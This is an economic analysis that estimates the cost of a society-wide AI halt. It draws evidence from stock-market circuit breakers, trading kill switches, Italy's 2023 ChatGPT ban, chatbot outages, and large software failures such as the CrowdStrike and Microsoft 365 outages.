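The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices became less volatile. But the group was judging its own system, since it consisted of the exchanges and their industry regulator, with advisers from large trading firms. Prices might also have settled without a halt. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market and thought it would probably have been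 fine without the halts (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

In most categories of security, the five most active firms accounted for a larger share of trades at the reopening than at an ordinary opening. If a halt had switched off those firms' programs, the market would have had to restart without the traders it depended on most.

China's circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5 percent move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended it for the day. On the first day the index fell 5 percent, trading stopped and restarted, and the index reached the second threshold about six minutes later. On 7 January trading ended less than half an hour after it began. The regulator then suspended the mechanism and said its negative effect had outweighed the positive, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit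 Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). Shares in Shanghai had fallen 12 percent since the end of December, and those in Shenzhen 15 percent, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

Many traders blamed a magnet effect, in which investors who expect a halt may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later. Their selling pushes the index closer to the threshold, which makes other investors more afraid. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which this happens. It also reports that price swings, trading and the risk of sharp falls in S&P 500 futures all increased as the market neared a threshold between 2013 and 2020. Some of that increase might occur without circuit breakers, because the index gets close to a threshold only on days of very bad news.

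The evidence from China mostly supports the magnet effect. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of the two days, found that the halts delayed price discovery and made prices more volatile. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) estimated from a small group of Chinese shares that the magnet effect of the shares' own price limits grew sixfold as the index came within 3 percent of a market-wide halt.

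The American evidence from 2020 points the other way. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell 6.07 percent, short of the 7 percent threshold for a halt. On the four days when trading was halted, the index kept falling after trading resumed but never reached the 13 percent threshold for a second halt. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, said in a press release that it had found traders tended to hold back just before the halts.

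These findings may be compatible. A 15-minute stop is a small inconvenience, whereas China's second threshold stopped trading until the next day and was only two percentage points from the first. American regulators had seen a similar problem in October 1997, when a 7.2 percent fall closed the market for the day and many people thought the narrow gap between the two thresholds had encouraged selling. The working group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent threshold because the market has never come near it under the current rules.

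An AI halt would resemble China's second threshold much more than a 15-minute pause, because it would last days and might have no announced end. The rush to sell beforehand could be severe, so advance notice, which cut the retailer's losses by a third in the earlier example, could increase losses in financial markets. A government could avoid much of the rush by announcing the halt when markets are closed, as Roosevelt did when he announced his bank holiday on a Sunday.

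### Unplanned stops

At 9:41 p.m. Eastern time on 27 November 2025, CME Group, which runs one of the world's largest exchanges for futures and other derivatives, told clients that its markets had halted. The cooling system at a data centre near Chicago had failed (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). The outage lasted more than ten hours and disrupted trading in shares, currencies, bonds and commodities (Rigzone, *CME Futures Outage Disrupts Trading*, 2025). When the next session opened on Sunday evening, S&P 500 futures were down only 0.1 percent (Insurance Journal, *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage*, 2025).

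The Tokyo Stock Exchange lost all trading on 1 October 2020, when a piece of hardware failed and the backup did not take over. Trading resumed the next morning, and the Nikkei index closed less than 1 percent lower that day.

Both stops did little harm by this measure, but an index doesn't measure the harm to an individual hedger. An airline that meant to fix its fuel price on the night of the CME outage might have paid more the next week, while the fuel seller gained the same amount. The overall loss is that the airline carried a risk it had wanted to pass on. Both exchanges were also expected to reopen within a day or so, and the CME failure came on the night of Thanksgiving, when most of Wall Street was closed. An AI halt on an ordinary weekday would come during normal trading and without an expected quick end.

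### Firms that must be able to stop their own algorithms

Financial regulators already require small-scale kill switches. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to automatically block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. In the European Union, technical rules called RTS 6 require firms that use trading algorithms to be able to immediately cancel all their unfilled orders at every trading venue.

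The usual argument for such rules is the failure at Knight Capital, an American broker. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) cites Knight's out-of-control algorithms and the 2010 crash as reasons to care about orderly trading. On 1 August 2012, new software reached only some of Knight's servers, and old code on another began sending orders without stopping. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. If the loss had built up evenly, stopping the program after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013 for breaking Rule 15c3-5.

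Trading firms are therefore better prepared than most organisations. In the Kiteworks survey, 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to stop an AI agent. But cancelling orders does not remove the shares and contracts a firm already holds. By the time Knight stopped its program, it had built up positions worth several billion dollars and had to find someone to take them. One firm can do that by selling at a discount. If every firm used its kill function at once, each would be left with positions it could neither hedge nor sell.

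The rules also mostly assume that the algorithm is faulty, in which case turning it off stops the loss from growing. If a government instead turns off a working program that was hedging a bank's loans, the bank's risk starts growing. A halt order could reduce this danger by allowing programs that only shrink firms' existing positions to run for the first day or two.

### What a halt would do to AI companies' share prices

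Even a short halt would probably cause a large fall in the shares of AI companies. The only detailed model of a related event comes from Bayesian Investor, a blog whose author owns AI shares. It predicts that the S&P 500 would immediately fall 27.8 percent if training of new models were paused for two years from 2028 while existing models kept running.

The length of the pause has little effect on the predicted fall in share prices, because prices depend mostly on profits many years ahead. The fall is 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year pause. The model predicts that shares in companies outside AI would fall 12 percent at first and almost fully recover after a year.

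These figures deserve little weight. The model assumes that without a pause investors would expect economic growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2040, far above anything on record. It also produces an $840 trillion loss in the value of the AI sector, more than 11 times its estimate of the whole market's value.

A simple formula can adapt the model's results to a halt:

$$\text{fall in price} \approx \frac{\text{profit lost in the halt}}{\text{company's value}} + \Delta p \times d$$

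Here Δ*p* is the rise in the probability that investors assign to lasting restrictions, and *d* is how far the price would fall if those restrictions came. Suppose a company is worth $3 trillion and earns $100 billion a year in profit. A 30-day halt that wiped out its profit for those days would cost it $8.2 billion, or 0.3 percent of its value. Nearly all of a large price fall would therefore come from the second term.

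The table uses the blog's predicted falls as *d* and leaves out the small first term.

| Group of companies | Predicted fall in a two-year training pause | Fall if a halt raises the probability of such a pause by 20 points | Fall if it raises it by 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of the most advanced models | 69% | 14% | 34% |
| Chip makers | 56% | 11% | 28% |
| AI applications | 44% | 9% | 22% |
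| Large data-centre operators | 34% | 7% | 17% |
| Whole S&P 500 | 28% | 6% | 14% |

A fall of 7 to 14 percent in AI companies' share prices seems a reasonable middle case. The fall would be smaller if the government gave a believable restart date, and larger if investors concluded that it might order a halt every year. Chip makers' shares could fall a lot even if they lost no sales during the halt, because their price depends on what their customers plan to build.

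An estimator should report the fall in share prices but not add it to lost output. If the $3 trillion company loses $8.2 billion of profit, its shares should fall by about $8.2 billion as a result. Lost value added already includes that profit, so adding the two would count it twice. The rest of the fall reflects investors' doubts about the company's future profits. If the lasting restrictions never come, the company earns those profits and the shares recover. If they do come, their cost belongs in an estimate of those restrictions.

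A lower price is also partly a transfer, from people who sell AI shares after the halt to the people who buy them.

A price fall can still reduce output indirectly, and an estimator should count that loss. Lower share prices make it harder for AI companies to raise money and lead households to spend less. If American households lost $3 trillion and cut their yearly spending by three cents for each dollar lost, which is within the usual range of estimates, spending would fall by $90 billion a year. Some of that would be lost output, unless shares recovered within weeks or lower interest rates made up the difference.

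## What happened when AI tools were withdrawn

People have lost access to AI tools a few times. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and technical failures have taken it offline for hours at a time. In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two new models. These cases show what users did without the tools, although none came close to a society-wide halt.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

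In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data because it saw no legal basis for using such data to train models. OpenAI cut off users in Italy. According to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024), they had no access from 31 March until 28 April, when OpenAI met the authority's demands.

The best evidence on lost output comes from GitHub, which records what each developer does and when. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France on the Monday and Tuesday before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the Monday and Tuesday after it. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in places without the ban from the change in Italy. For example, suppose the number of developers per 1,000 who publish a release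 on a given day falls from 24 to 14 in Italy after the ban and rises from 20 to 22 elsewhere. The estimated effect is a loss of 12 per 1,000, because Italy would presumably have gained 2 without the ban.

The result was close to this example. Among developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the ban lowered the chance of publishing a release on a given day by 1.2 percentage points, about half the usual 2.4 percent. The effect was gone by the third working day. Developers without an affiliation showed no change, and broader measures of activity showed no significant change for either group. The 50 percent figure depends on very few events. The sample had about 960 affiliated Italians, so the drop is roughly 23 releases. The margin of error on the 50 percent figure runs from about 10 to 90 percent.

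A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a study of more than 36,000 developers. They added Spain to the comparison, covered four working days on each side of the ban, and measured whether a developer did any productive work on GitHub each day. They found no overall change. Developers they classed as less experienced, those with accounts opened in 2017 or later, were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days. Project owners also accepted more of these developers' proposed changes. After correcting for the number of results tested, the gain in output was at best marginally significant, but the gain in accepted changes remained significant.

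Their explanation changed too. In 2023 they thought developers had lost time looking for ways around the ban. In 2024 they suggested that ChatGPT's mistakes had slowed novices down, and cited a study in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong. They say working hours don't explain the gain, but by their own measure the less experienced Italians were active for about 16 percent more hours, so part of the gain may come from working longer.

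The later paper doesn't explain why the 50 percent drop disappeared. The most likely reason is the change of measure. A developer stuck on a bug can still upload code every day, but can't publish a release until the bug is fixed. In the later study, the chance that a developer closed an issue (a logged bug or request) on a given day also fell by about a third. The ban may therefore have made work harder to finish without reducing the number of days people worked. In both papers, losses were clearest among developers with older accounts.

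*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. It matched the Italians with similar developers in the other two countries and counted new projects, commits and proposed code changes. Italian developers' output fell by 6.4 percent during the ban and recovered afterwards. Among the newest quarter of developers, output fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. More experienced developers showed no significant change.

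| Study | Developers | Compared with | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | Two working days before and after | Releases down about 50 percent among affiliated developers |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | No overall change, less experienced developers up about 10 percent |
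| Bonabi and colleagues (2025) | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output down 6.4 percent, newest developers down 15.2 percent |

The 6.4 percent may be slightly too high, because Italian output had already fallen by about 6 percent relative to the matched developers between the eighth week before the ban and the week just before it, although no single week in that period differed significantly from the final one. Measured against that final week alone, which is a noisy baseline, output fell by an average of 4.7 percent during the ban: 7.9 percent in the first week, 2.9 percent in the second, 0.7 percent in the third and 7.4 percent in the fourth.

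The two teams' findings on novices contradict each other. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, since Kreitmeir and Raschky class about half of all accounts as less experienced, while Bonabi and colleagues look at the newest quarter. The longer study is the better guide to a halt of several weeks, because four days is too short to complete most software projects.

### How users got around the ban

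Many Italians probably never lost access. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day of the ban, and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9 percent. Many companies forbid such tools on company computers, so people working at home could get around the ban more easily.

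Users who kept their access make the measured effect smaller than the true one, as do developers who had never used ChatGPT. In rough terms,

$$\text{measured fall} = u \times (1 - v) \times d$$

where *u* is the share of developers who used ChatGPT, *v* is the share of those users who got around the ban, and *d* is the fall in output for a user who really lost it. If 60 percent used ChatGPT and a fifth of them got around the ban, a measured fall of 6.4 percent means that each user who lost access produced 13 percent less. If 30 percent used it and half got around the ban, the figure is 43 percent. Nobody measured *u* or *v* among these developers, so the data fit both.

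Bonabi and colleagues checked whether VPN use affected their results by looking only at the first week, when they expected few people to have set up a VPN. The results were similar, but the check is weak because searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day.

The teams also disagree about whether Italians could switch to another chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Google's Bard were available. Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024, which would mean neither was available. However, they don't list Microsoft's Bing chat, which launched in February 2023 and ran on an OpenAI model.

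GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant, also kept working. Output fell by 5.2 percent in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 percent in projects written in other languages. Bonabi and colleagues conclude that few developers switched to Copilot. The smaller drop in supported languages is what one would expect if some had switched, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

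### ChatGPT outages and the stock market

ChatGPT outages come without warning, so researchers can use them as natural experiments. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, and found that US share trading volume fell significantly. The fall was about 10 percent of average volume, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. It was larger for companies with fresh news and began only about 30 minutes into an outage. Investors were therefore probably using ChatGPT to digest news, and still made the trades they had already planned. The delay fits a pattern in which losses start near zero and then grow, as the comparison with power cuts suggested for much AI work.

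Small investors also relied on ChatGPT. Their trades began to match AI's reading of the news almost as soon as it was released, and the match weakened during outages, according to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025).

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) found that small investors traded 5.6 percent less during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. This shows that they relied on the tool, but not that they were worse off without it. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed by 2.5 percent, and prices swung about 9 percent less. The paper suggests that ChatGPT gives many small investors the same view at the same time, and they overreact together. These results suggest that an outage makes the market slightly calmer. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also reports a drawback, as its statistical tests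 suggest that prices absorbed news more slowly during outages.

Hedge funds may lose money when AI is unavailable. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates that funds using generative AI earn 3 to 5 percent a year more than other funds after adjusting for risk, and uses outages to support the claim that AI is the cause. At 4 percent a year, a $1 billion fund would lose about $160,000 on each trading day without AI, but most of that would be a transfer to the investors on the other side of its trades.

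The Italian ban lasted four weeks, long enough to affect work that takes days. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that financial analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban and issued fewer profit forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Their earlier paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 9 percent worse than shares in less exposed ones. For a company worth 15 times its annual profit, 9 percent of its value is more than a year's profit, so four weeks of disruption can't account for the gap. Investors may have feared lasting restrictions, or something else may have affected those companies that month.

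*Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini outages up to November 2025. The study separates outages at one provider from simultaneous outages at several. Simultaneous outages more closely resemble a halt, because users who lose only one provider can switch to another.

### Four days without chatbots

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to work for four days without chatbots and keep a diary. Diaries can show how people cope at work, which records of trades and code don't.

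The participants put some tasks off until the study was over, which an estimator would count as recapture. They gave up on others and accepted lower quality, such as emails in unpolished English. A count of finished work would not measure that loss in quality. Some asked colleagues for help, which they had avoided for fear of being a burden, and found their help more useful than the chatbot's. Several felt that the work was more their own.

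Participants often underestimated how long a job would take without AI. If workers make the same mistake in surveys about how much time AI saves them, the American estimate that AI saves 2.2 percent of working hours is too low.

Ten volunteers are too small a sample to estimate a rate of loss, and the study probably missed the people who would have lost the most. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

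### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an American order led it to withdraw both from everyone, because it couldn't check users' nationality. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

OpenAI had found Italy's ban easier to apply because an internet address shows roughly where a user is, although people could get around the ban by using VPNs to change their address. An internet address doesn't show a user's nationality. An order that exempted hospitals could run into the same problem. If an AI company can't tell a hospital's requests from everyone else's, it has to cut the hospital off or leave other customers connected. An estimator should therefore ask which groups the supplier can tell apart, because the halt may reach far more people than the order names.

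The loss to customers was probably small and would be hard to measure. They had only three days to build anything around the new models, so most could go back to what they had used the week before. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models kept running, so a customer could lose at most the improvement over the next best model.

Suppose 10,000 developers each produce $1,000 of value a day, and Fable 5 made them 3 percent more productive than the older model did. Losing it for 12 working days would cost $3.6 million. Losing all AI for the same period would have cost $20 million if output had fallen by a sixth, as the European time savings imply. The suspension is a fair model for an order against one new product, but it provides little evidence about a full halt.

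### Scaling up to a halt

The Italian evidence on developers is the easiest to scale up, because the formula for the measured fall shows which values to change. If the companies switched off the models, VPNs would not help and only people who ran a model on their own computers would still have access, so *v* would be close to zero. Far more developers use AI now, so *u* might be 90 percent. With the two values of *d* that fit the Italian data, output would fall by 12 to 38 percent.

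The software companies in the earlier example add $2 billion of value a day and lose $333 million of it before they catch up. That loss is about 17 percent, which is within the range. Applying Italy's 6.4 percent directly would give $128 million. Both ends of the range could be wrong for today's tools. In 2023 ChatGPT answered questions and wrote short pieces of code, whereas agents now do whole tasks alone, so *d* has probably risen. The range is also based on counts of commits and similar activity, which may not reflect how much finished software developers produce. In the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, AI raised releases much less than commits. But in the first two working days of Italy's ban, affiliated developers' releases fell by about half, while broader activity showed no significant change.

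Output recovered in the second and third weeks of the ban. Some developers may have learned to manage without ChatGPT, but others had found a way back to it, and the data can't separate the two, so an estimate shouldn't treat the recovery as evidence that people adapt. It would be cautious to assume the loss stays at its first-week level for a month, since output was also well down in the fourth week.

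Little of this evidence can be extended beyond software. The stock-market studies cover a few hours at a time and measure trading, and a fall in trading is mostly not a loss of output. The AI that approves payments or sorts scans kept running in every withdrawal, so these cases can't show what happens when a required step stops.

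## Checking estimates against fleet-wide software failures

In a fleet-wide failure, every machine or service that shares one component fails at the same time. Such failures are the closest real events to a society-wide halt, so an estimator can use them to check estimates of how many users lose output and how long recovery takes. Three have published costs: the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, the Microsoft 365 outage of 12–13 November 2026, and the breakdown of the American air traffic network on 13 November 2026.

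### CrowdStrike's faulty file

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and watches for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, just after midnight in New York, the company sent Windows computers a file describing new attack patterns. The file had 21 fields, but the program expected 20, so it read memory outside its own data, which crashed Windows, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

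A checking tool should have rejected the file, but it had a bug. CrowdStrike had sent four similar files since March without trouble, and it trusted the tool. In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike promised to send such files to a small group of computers first.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, as were Windows computers that were offline during that time. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows devices. The crashes were so disruptive because many of CrowdStrike's customers are businesses that run critical services.

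Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed. According to GeekWire, someone had to start each one in safe mode, a minimal version of Windows, and delete the file. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. By 24 July more than 97 percent of the usual number of Windows computers were running Falcon again, and by 29 July about 99 percent were, within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include computers that never crashed. If the 8.5 million crashed computers were a third of the total, the 3 percent still missing on 24 July would be about 9 percent of those that crashed.

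At 15 minutes per machine, repairing 8.5 million machines takes about 2.1 million hours, which costs $106 million at $50 an hour. Most of the loss came from the time that machines, and the people who relied on them, spent waiting for a technician.

### Parametrix's $5.4 billion

The best-known estimate came five days after the CrowdStrike outage from Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) covers every Fortune 500 company except Microsoft. The outage disrupted about a quarter of these companies, at an estimated average cost of $44 million each.

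*CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (Parametrix, 2024) draws on records of past cloud failures and live monitoring of about 6,000 technology companies. About 700 of these reported a service interruption on the day of the outage, compared with about 300 on an ordinary workday. Parametrix then used its own model to estimate the cost of the disruption in dollars. It did not publish the model's formulas, so nobody outside the company can check that step.

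The losses were very uneven across industries. The six airlines lost about $860 million, or 1.7 days of revenue. Health and banking companies together lost $3.1 billion, about a third of a day's revenue. Manufacturers lost $36 million, about six minutes of revenue. A daily-output formula that applied one dependent share to the whole economy would have badly misjudged the losses in all three groups.

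Parametrix expected insurers to pay only 10 to 20 percent of the total, or $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion, because large companies bear much of any loss themselves and their policies have low limits. It took that ratio from past studies. CIO Dive reported that CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, estimated the insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion, but that estimate was not limited to the Fortune 500.

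According to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, the $5.4 billion estimate covers lost revenue and extra expenses. It leaves out smaller firms, public bodies, companies in other countries, and the customers and suppliers of the affected companies. It also excludes harm to patients, although the outage disrupted about a third of the American hospitals that Tully and colleagues could observe. If the estimate ignores recapture, it could be too high for the companies it covers and still be far below the worldwide cost.

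### Delta's half-billion

Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights over five days. It told American regulators that the cancellations had reduced its revenue by about $380 million, mainly through refunds and compensation, and added $170 million in costs, while saving $50 million on fuel (Fox Business' *Delta estimates CrowdStrike outage cost airline $380M in revenue*). The net loss was $500 million, or about $71,000 per cancelled flight.

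Delta's loss equals 58 percent of what Parametrix estimated for all six airlines, although the same file hit its competitors. *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that United and American recovered faster. Delta said it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Parametrix published its estimate within days, before it could have known how slow Delta's recovery would be.

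Delta's accounts are also a poor measure of the loss to society. They include compensation in cash or air miles, which is a transfer from Delta to its passengers, and leave out most of the time that about 1.3 million customers lost. If each customer lost ten hours, worth $30 an hour, that adds $390 million.

Delta and CrowdStrike are still arguing over who should pay, though the answer won't change the total loss. CrowdStrike's lawyer said its liability should be under $10 million (Associated Press, *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame*, 2024). In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025).

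### A day without Outlook, Teams and Copilot

On Thursday 12 November 2026, Microsoft's business email service began to fail around the world. Microsoft's preliminary review, reported in EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026), traces the failure to a hidden defect in gateway software, which sits between users and the email servers. The defect had been there since July but caused trouble only when Microsoft's systems moved traffic from Teams, its meeting and chat service, to a gateway that also handled email. Nearly 14 percent of that gateway's capacity was already out of use. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of its servers were not responding.

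The outage also took down Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, so it included a small AI halt. The published estimates don't separate the loss of Copilot from the loss of email, which was probably much larger.

Many people kept working during the outage. Some Americans phoned colleagues or walked over to their desks, and others went home early, according to the Chicago Crusader's *Microsoft restores Outlook, Teams after daylong global outage*. In Australia, courts lost their video links and some job seekers missed online interviews. A Bulgarian news report, *Над 7 млрд. долара щети* (2026), says that British health services switched to paper records and a Taiwanese financial firm confirmed share trades by fax. The Indian airline IndiGo lost its email support but kept flying, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Delta could not do the same in 2024 because the computers that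 crashed ran its operations.

Published accounts of the outage's length range from 18 to 38 hours. Microsoft's review gives 23 hours and 50 minutes, CyberCube counts 18 hours of severe disruption and about 38 hours in total, and the Bulgarian report gives more than 35. Much of the gap depends on whether the count ends when most users regained access or when the last ones did. The length used changes the hourly loss, since $7 billion comes to $390 million an hour over 18 hours but $180 million over 38.

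### Where the $7 billion comes from

The $7 billion is an estimate by the Anderson Economic Group, an American consultancy, of the cost to employers and users (CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026)). Antena 3's *Las 18 horas de desconexión de Microsoft* reports the assumption behind it. Of about 430 million users, most suffered only inconvenience, but up to 26 million on Thursday and 51 million on Friday lost enough work to cause an economic loss. Dividing the total by the number of affected user-days gives

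$$\frac{\$7\ \text{billion}}{26\ \text{million} + 51\ \text{million}} \approx \$91$$

An American worker produces roughly $750 per working day, so $91 is about an hour's output, which is a believable loss for someone who needed the service.

The number of affected users is much less certain. Patrick Anderson, who runs the consultancy, told CNN that the estimate was "a starting point" and that nobody knew the full scale. The same $91 would give a total of $3.9 billion if 5 percent of users had lost output each day, and $15.6 billion if 20 percent had. CBS News was still reporting about $7 billion in December, so the first estimate seems to have remained in use.

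The American share of the estimate also looks odd. Anderson puts the combined American loss from the Microsoft outage and the flight stoppage at $6.1 billion. Subtracting $1.9 billion for the flights leaves $4.2 billion, or 60 percent of the Microsoft total. At $91 per user-day, that is 46 million American user-days. Even if all 26 million people affected on Thursday were Americans, another 20 million Americans would have had to lose output on Friday. But in *We Let the World Down*, Ehsan (2026) reports that Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, said American service returned before the stock market opened that day and that Europe and Asia fared worse. The consultancy probably assigned a higher loss to each American user, so $91 would be an average of quite different figures.

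Anderson also said the total could rise if Microsoft had to refund customers, perhaps by about $800 million a day. But refunds transfer money from Microsoft to its customers and don't add to the overall loss. The amount also seems too high, since Microsoft's entire revenue in the previous quarter was about $1 billion a day, although contracts can promise credits worth more than the lost hours of service. Althoff estimated that Microsoft lost more than $200 million in revenue.

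Insurers expected to pay far less than $7 billion. Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, reports that CyberCube thought the insured loss would most likely be under $100 million and at most $350 million. The credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated $300 million to $500 million, and the broker Acrisure estimated $700 million. These figures are 1 to 10 percent of Anderson's total.

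The gap doesn't prove that Anderson's total is too high, because many policies pay only after a waiting period of 8 to 12 hours, and only if they cover accidental failures at an outside supplier. If insurance covered 10 to 20 percent of the total, as in Parametrix's ratio, insured losses of $100 million to $700 million imply a total between $0.5 billion and $7 billion. That ratio describes large American companies, though, and insurance could well have covered a smaller share of the Microsoft loss.

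CyberCube estimated insured losses for both events, so its figures allow a fairer comparison. It expected the CrowdStrike outage to cost insurers at least four times as much as the Microsoft outage, although the Microsoft outage affected about 50 times as many users as the number of computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage. The number of people who lose a service is a poor guide to the damage unless the estimator also knows what they use it for.

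### Grounded flights

The American air traffic network failed at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, a few hours after email had largely recovered. The failure destabilised 17 of the 22 centres that direct planes between airports, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a ground stop, which keeps planes from taking off. CityNews reported that it was the longest nationwide stop in 25 years and that a routine router replacement had overloaded the system. The FAA was still investigating the cause.

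Flights resumed within a day, but the disruption lasted longer. Airlines had already cancelled about 1,500 flights for Sunday, two days after the failure. By then planes and crews were in the wrong cities, and there were too few empty seats for stranded passengers. If planes normally fly 85 percent full, the passengers from one cancelled flight fill the empty seats on nearly six others.

Anderson put the loss at $1.9 billion. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day but warned that the stop did not cause all of them, while the tracking site Flightradar24 counted a little over 6,600. These counts imply a loss of between $150,000 and $290,000 per cancelled flight, two to four times Delta's figure. The higher cost could reflect delayed flights and passengers' own losses, which Delta's accounts mostly leave out.

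IATA, the airlines' international trade body, estimates in *Air Traffic Control Delays in the US* (2026) that FAA-related delays cost $10.9 billion between 2015 and 2025, or about $1 billion a year. At that rate, the estimated cost of the single failure equals nearly two years of delays, though the two studies may not count the same things.

An order that cuts flights gradually costs less per day. In November 2025, with controllers scarce during a government shutdown, the FAA ordered airlines to reduce flights at 40 airports in steps. Airlines for America's *News Updates* estimated that a 10 percent cut would cost $285 million to $580 million a day, depending on how many passengers could find seats on the remaining flights. The trade group's members wanted full schedules, so its estimate may be high. The range still shows how much the cost depends on rebooking, even when most of a service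 keeps running.

The table compares the published losses. The last row is Anderson's inflation-adjusted figure for the 2003 blackout, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

| Event | Published loss | Who the estimate covers | Loss per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion | About 125 large American companies | $44 million per company |
| CrowdStrike, Delta only | $500 million | One airline | $71,000 per cancelled flight |
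| Microsoft 365, 2026 | About $7 billion | Employers and users worldwide | $91 per affected user-day, or $16 per user |
| Ground stop, 2026 | $1.9 billion | American flights | $150,000 to $290,000 per cancelled flight |
| Blackout, 2003 | $10.7 billion | People without power | $214 per person |

### Checking the estimate for AI

Anderson estimates that 6 percent of users lost output on Thursday and 12 percent on Friday. The share may have risen because the outage began around midday in the United States but covered all or most of Friday's working hours in Asia and Europe, not because more people ran out of things to do.

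We can use these shares to check the daily-output figures for AI. If Americans lost all the time that AI saves them, the cost would be about $1.8 billion a day, or $29 for each of the roughly 63 million Americans who use AI for work in a given week. Anderson's $7 billion, spread over all 430 million Microsoft users for two days, is about $8 per user per day. Higher American output per worker explains part of the difference. The rest suggests that $1.8 billion may be too high for the first day or two of a halt, when people can put off much of the work they do with AI, as they did with email.

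The email comparison is misleading for AI that performs a required step. If a bank can't approve payments without AI, the airlines' loss of 1.7 days of revenue is a better guide. An estimator should therefore use the $91 figure only for workers who can still do most of their job without AI, and check estimates for AI that performs required steps against failures like the airlines'.

### Restarting AI after a halt

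Microsoft ended its outage by repairing its own servers, and users got their email back without doing anything. After the CrowdStrike outage, customers had to repair their own machines, and Parametrix found that companies relying on physical computers took longer to recover than those using the cloud.

Chatbots and coding assistants mostly run in data centres, so companies could restore them centrally, as Microsoft did. AI in phones, cameras and factory machines could take much longer to restore if a halt order required owners to delete the software. An order to disable the software without deleting it would be cheaper to reverse but easier to evade.

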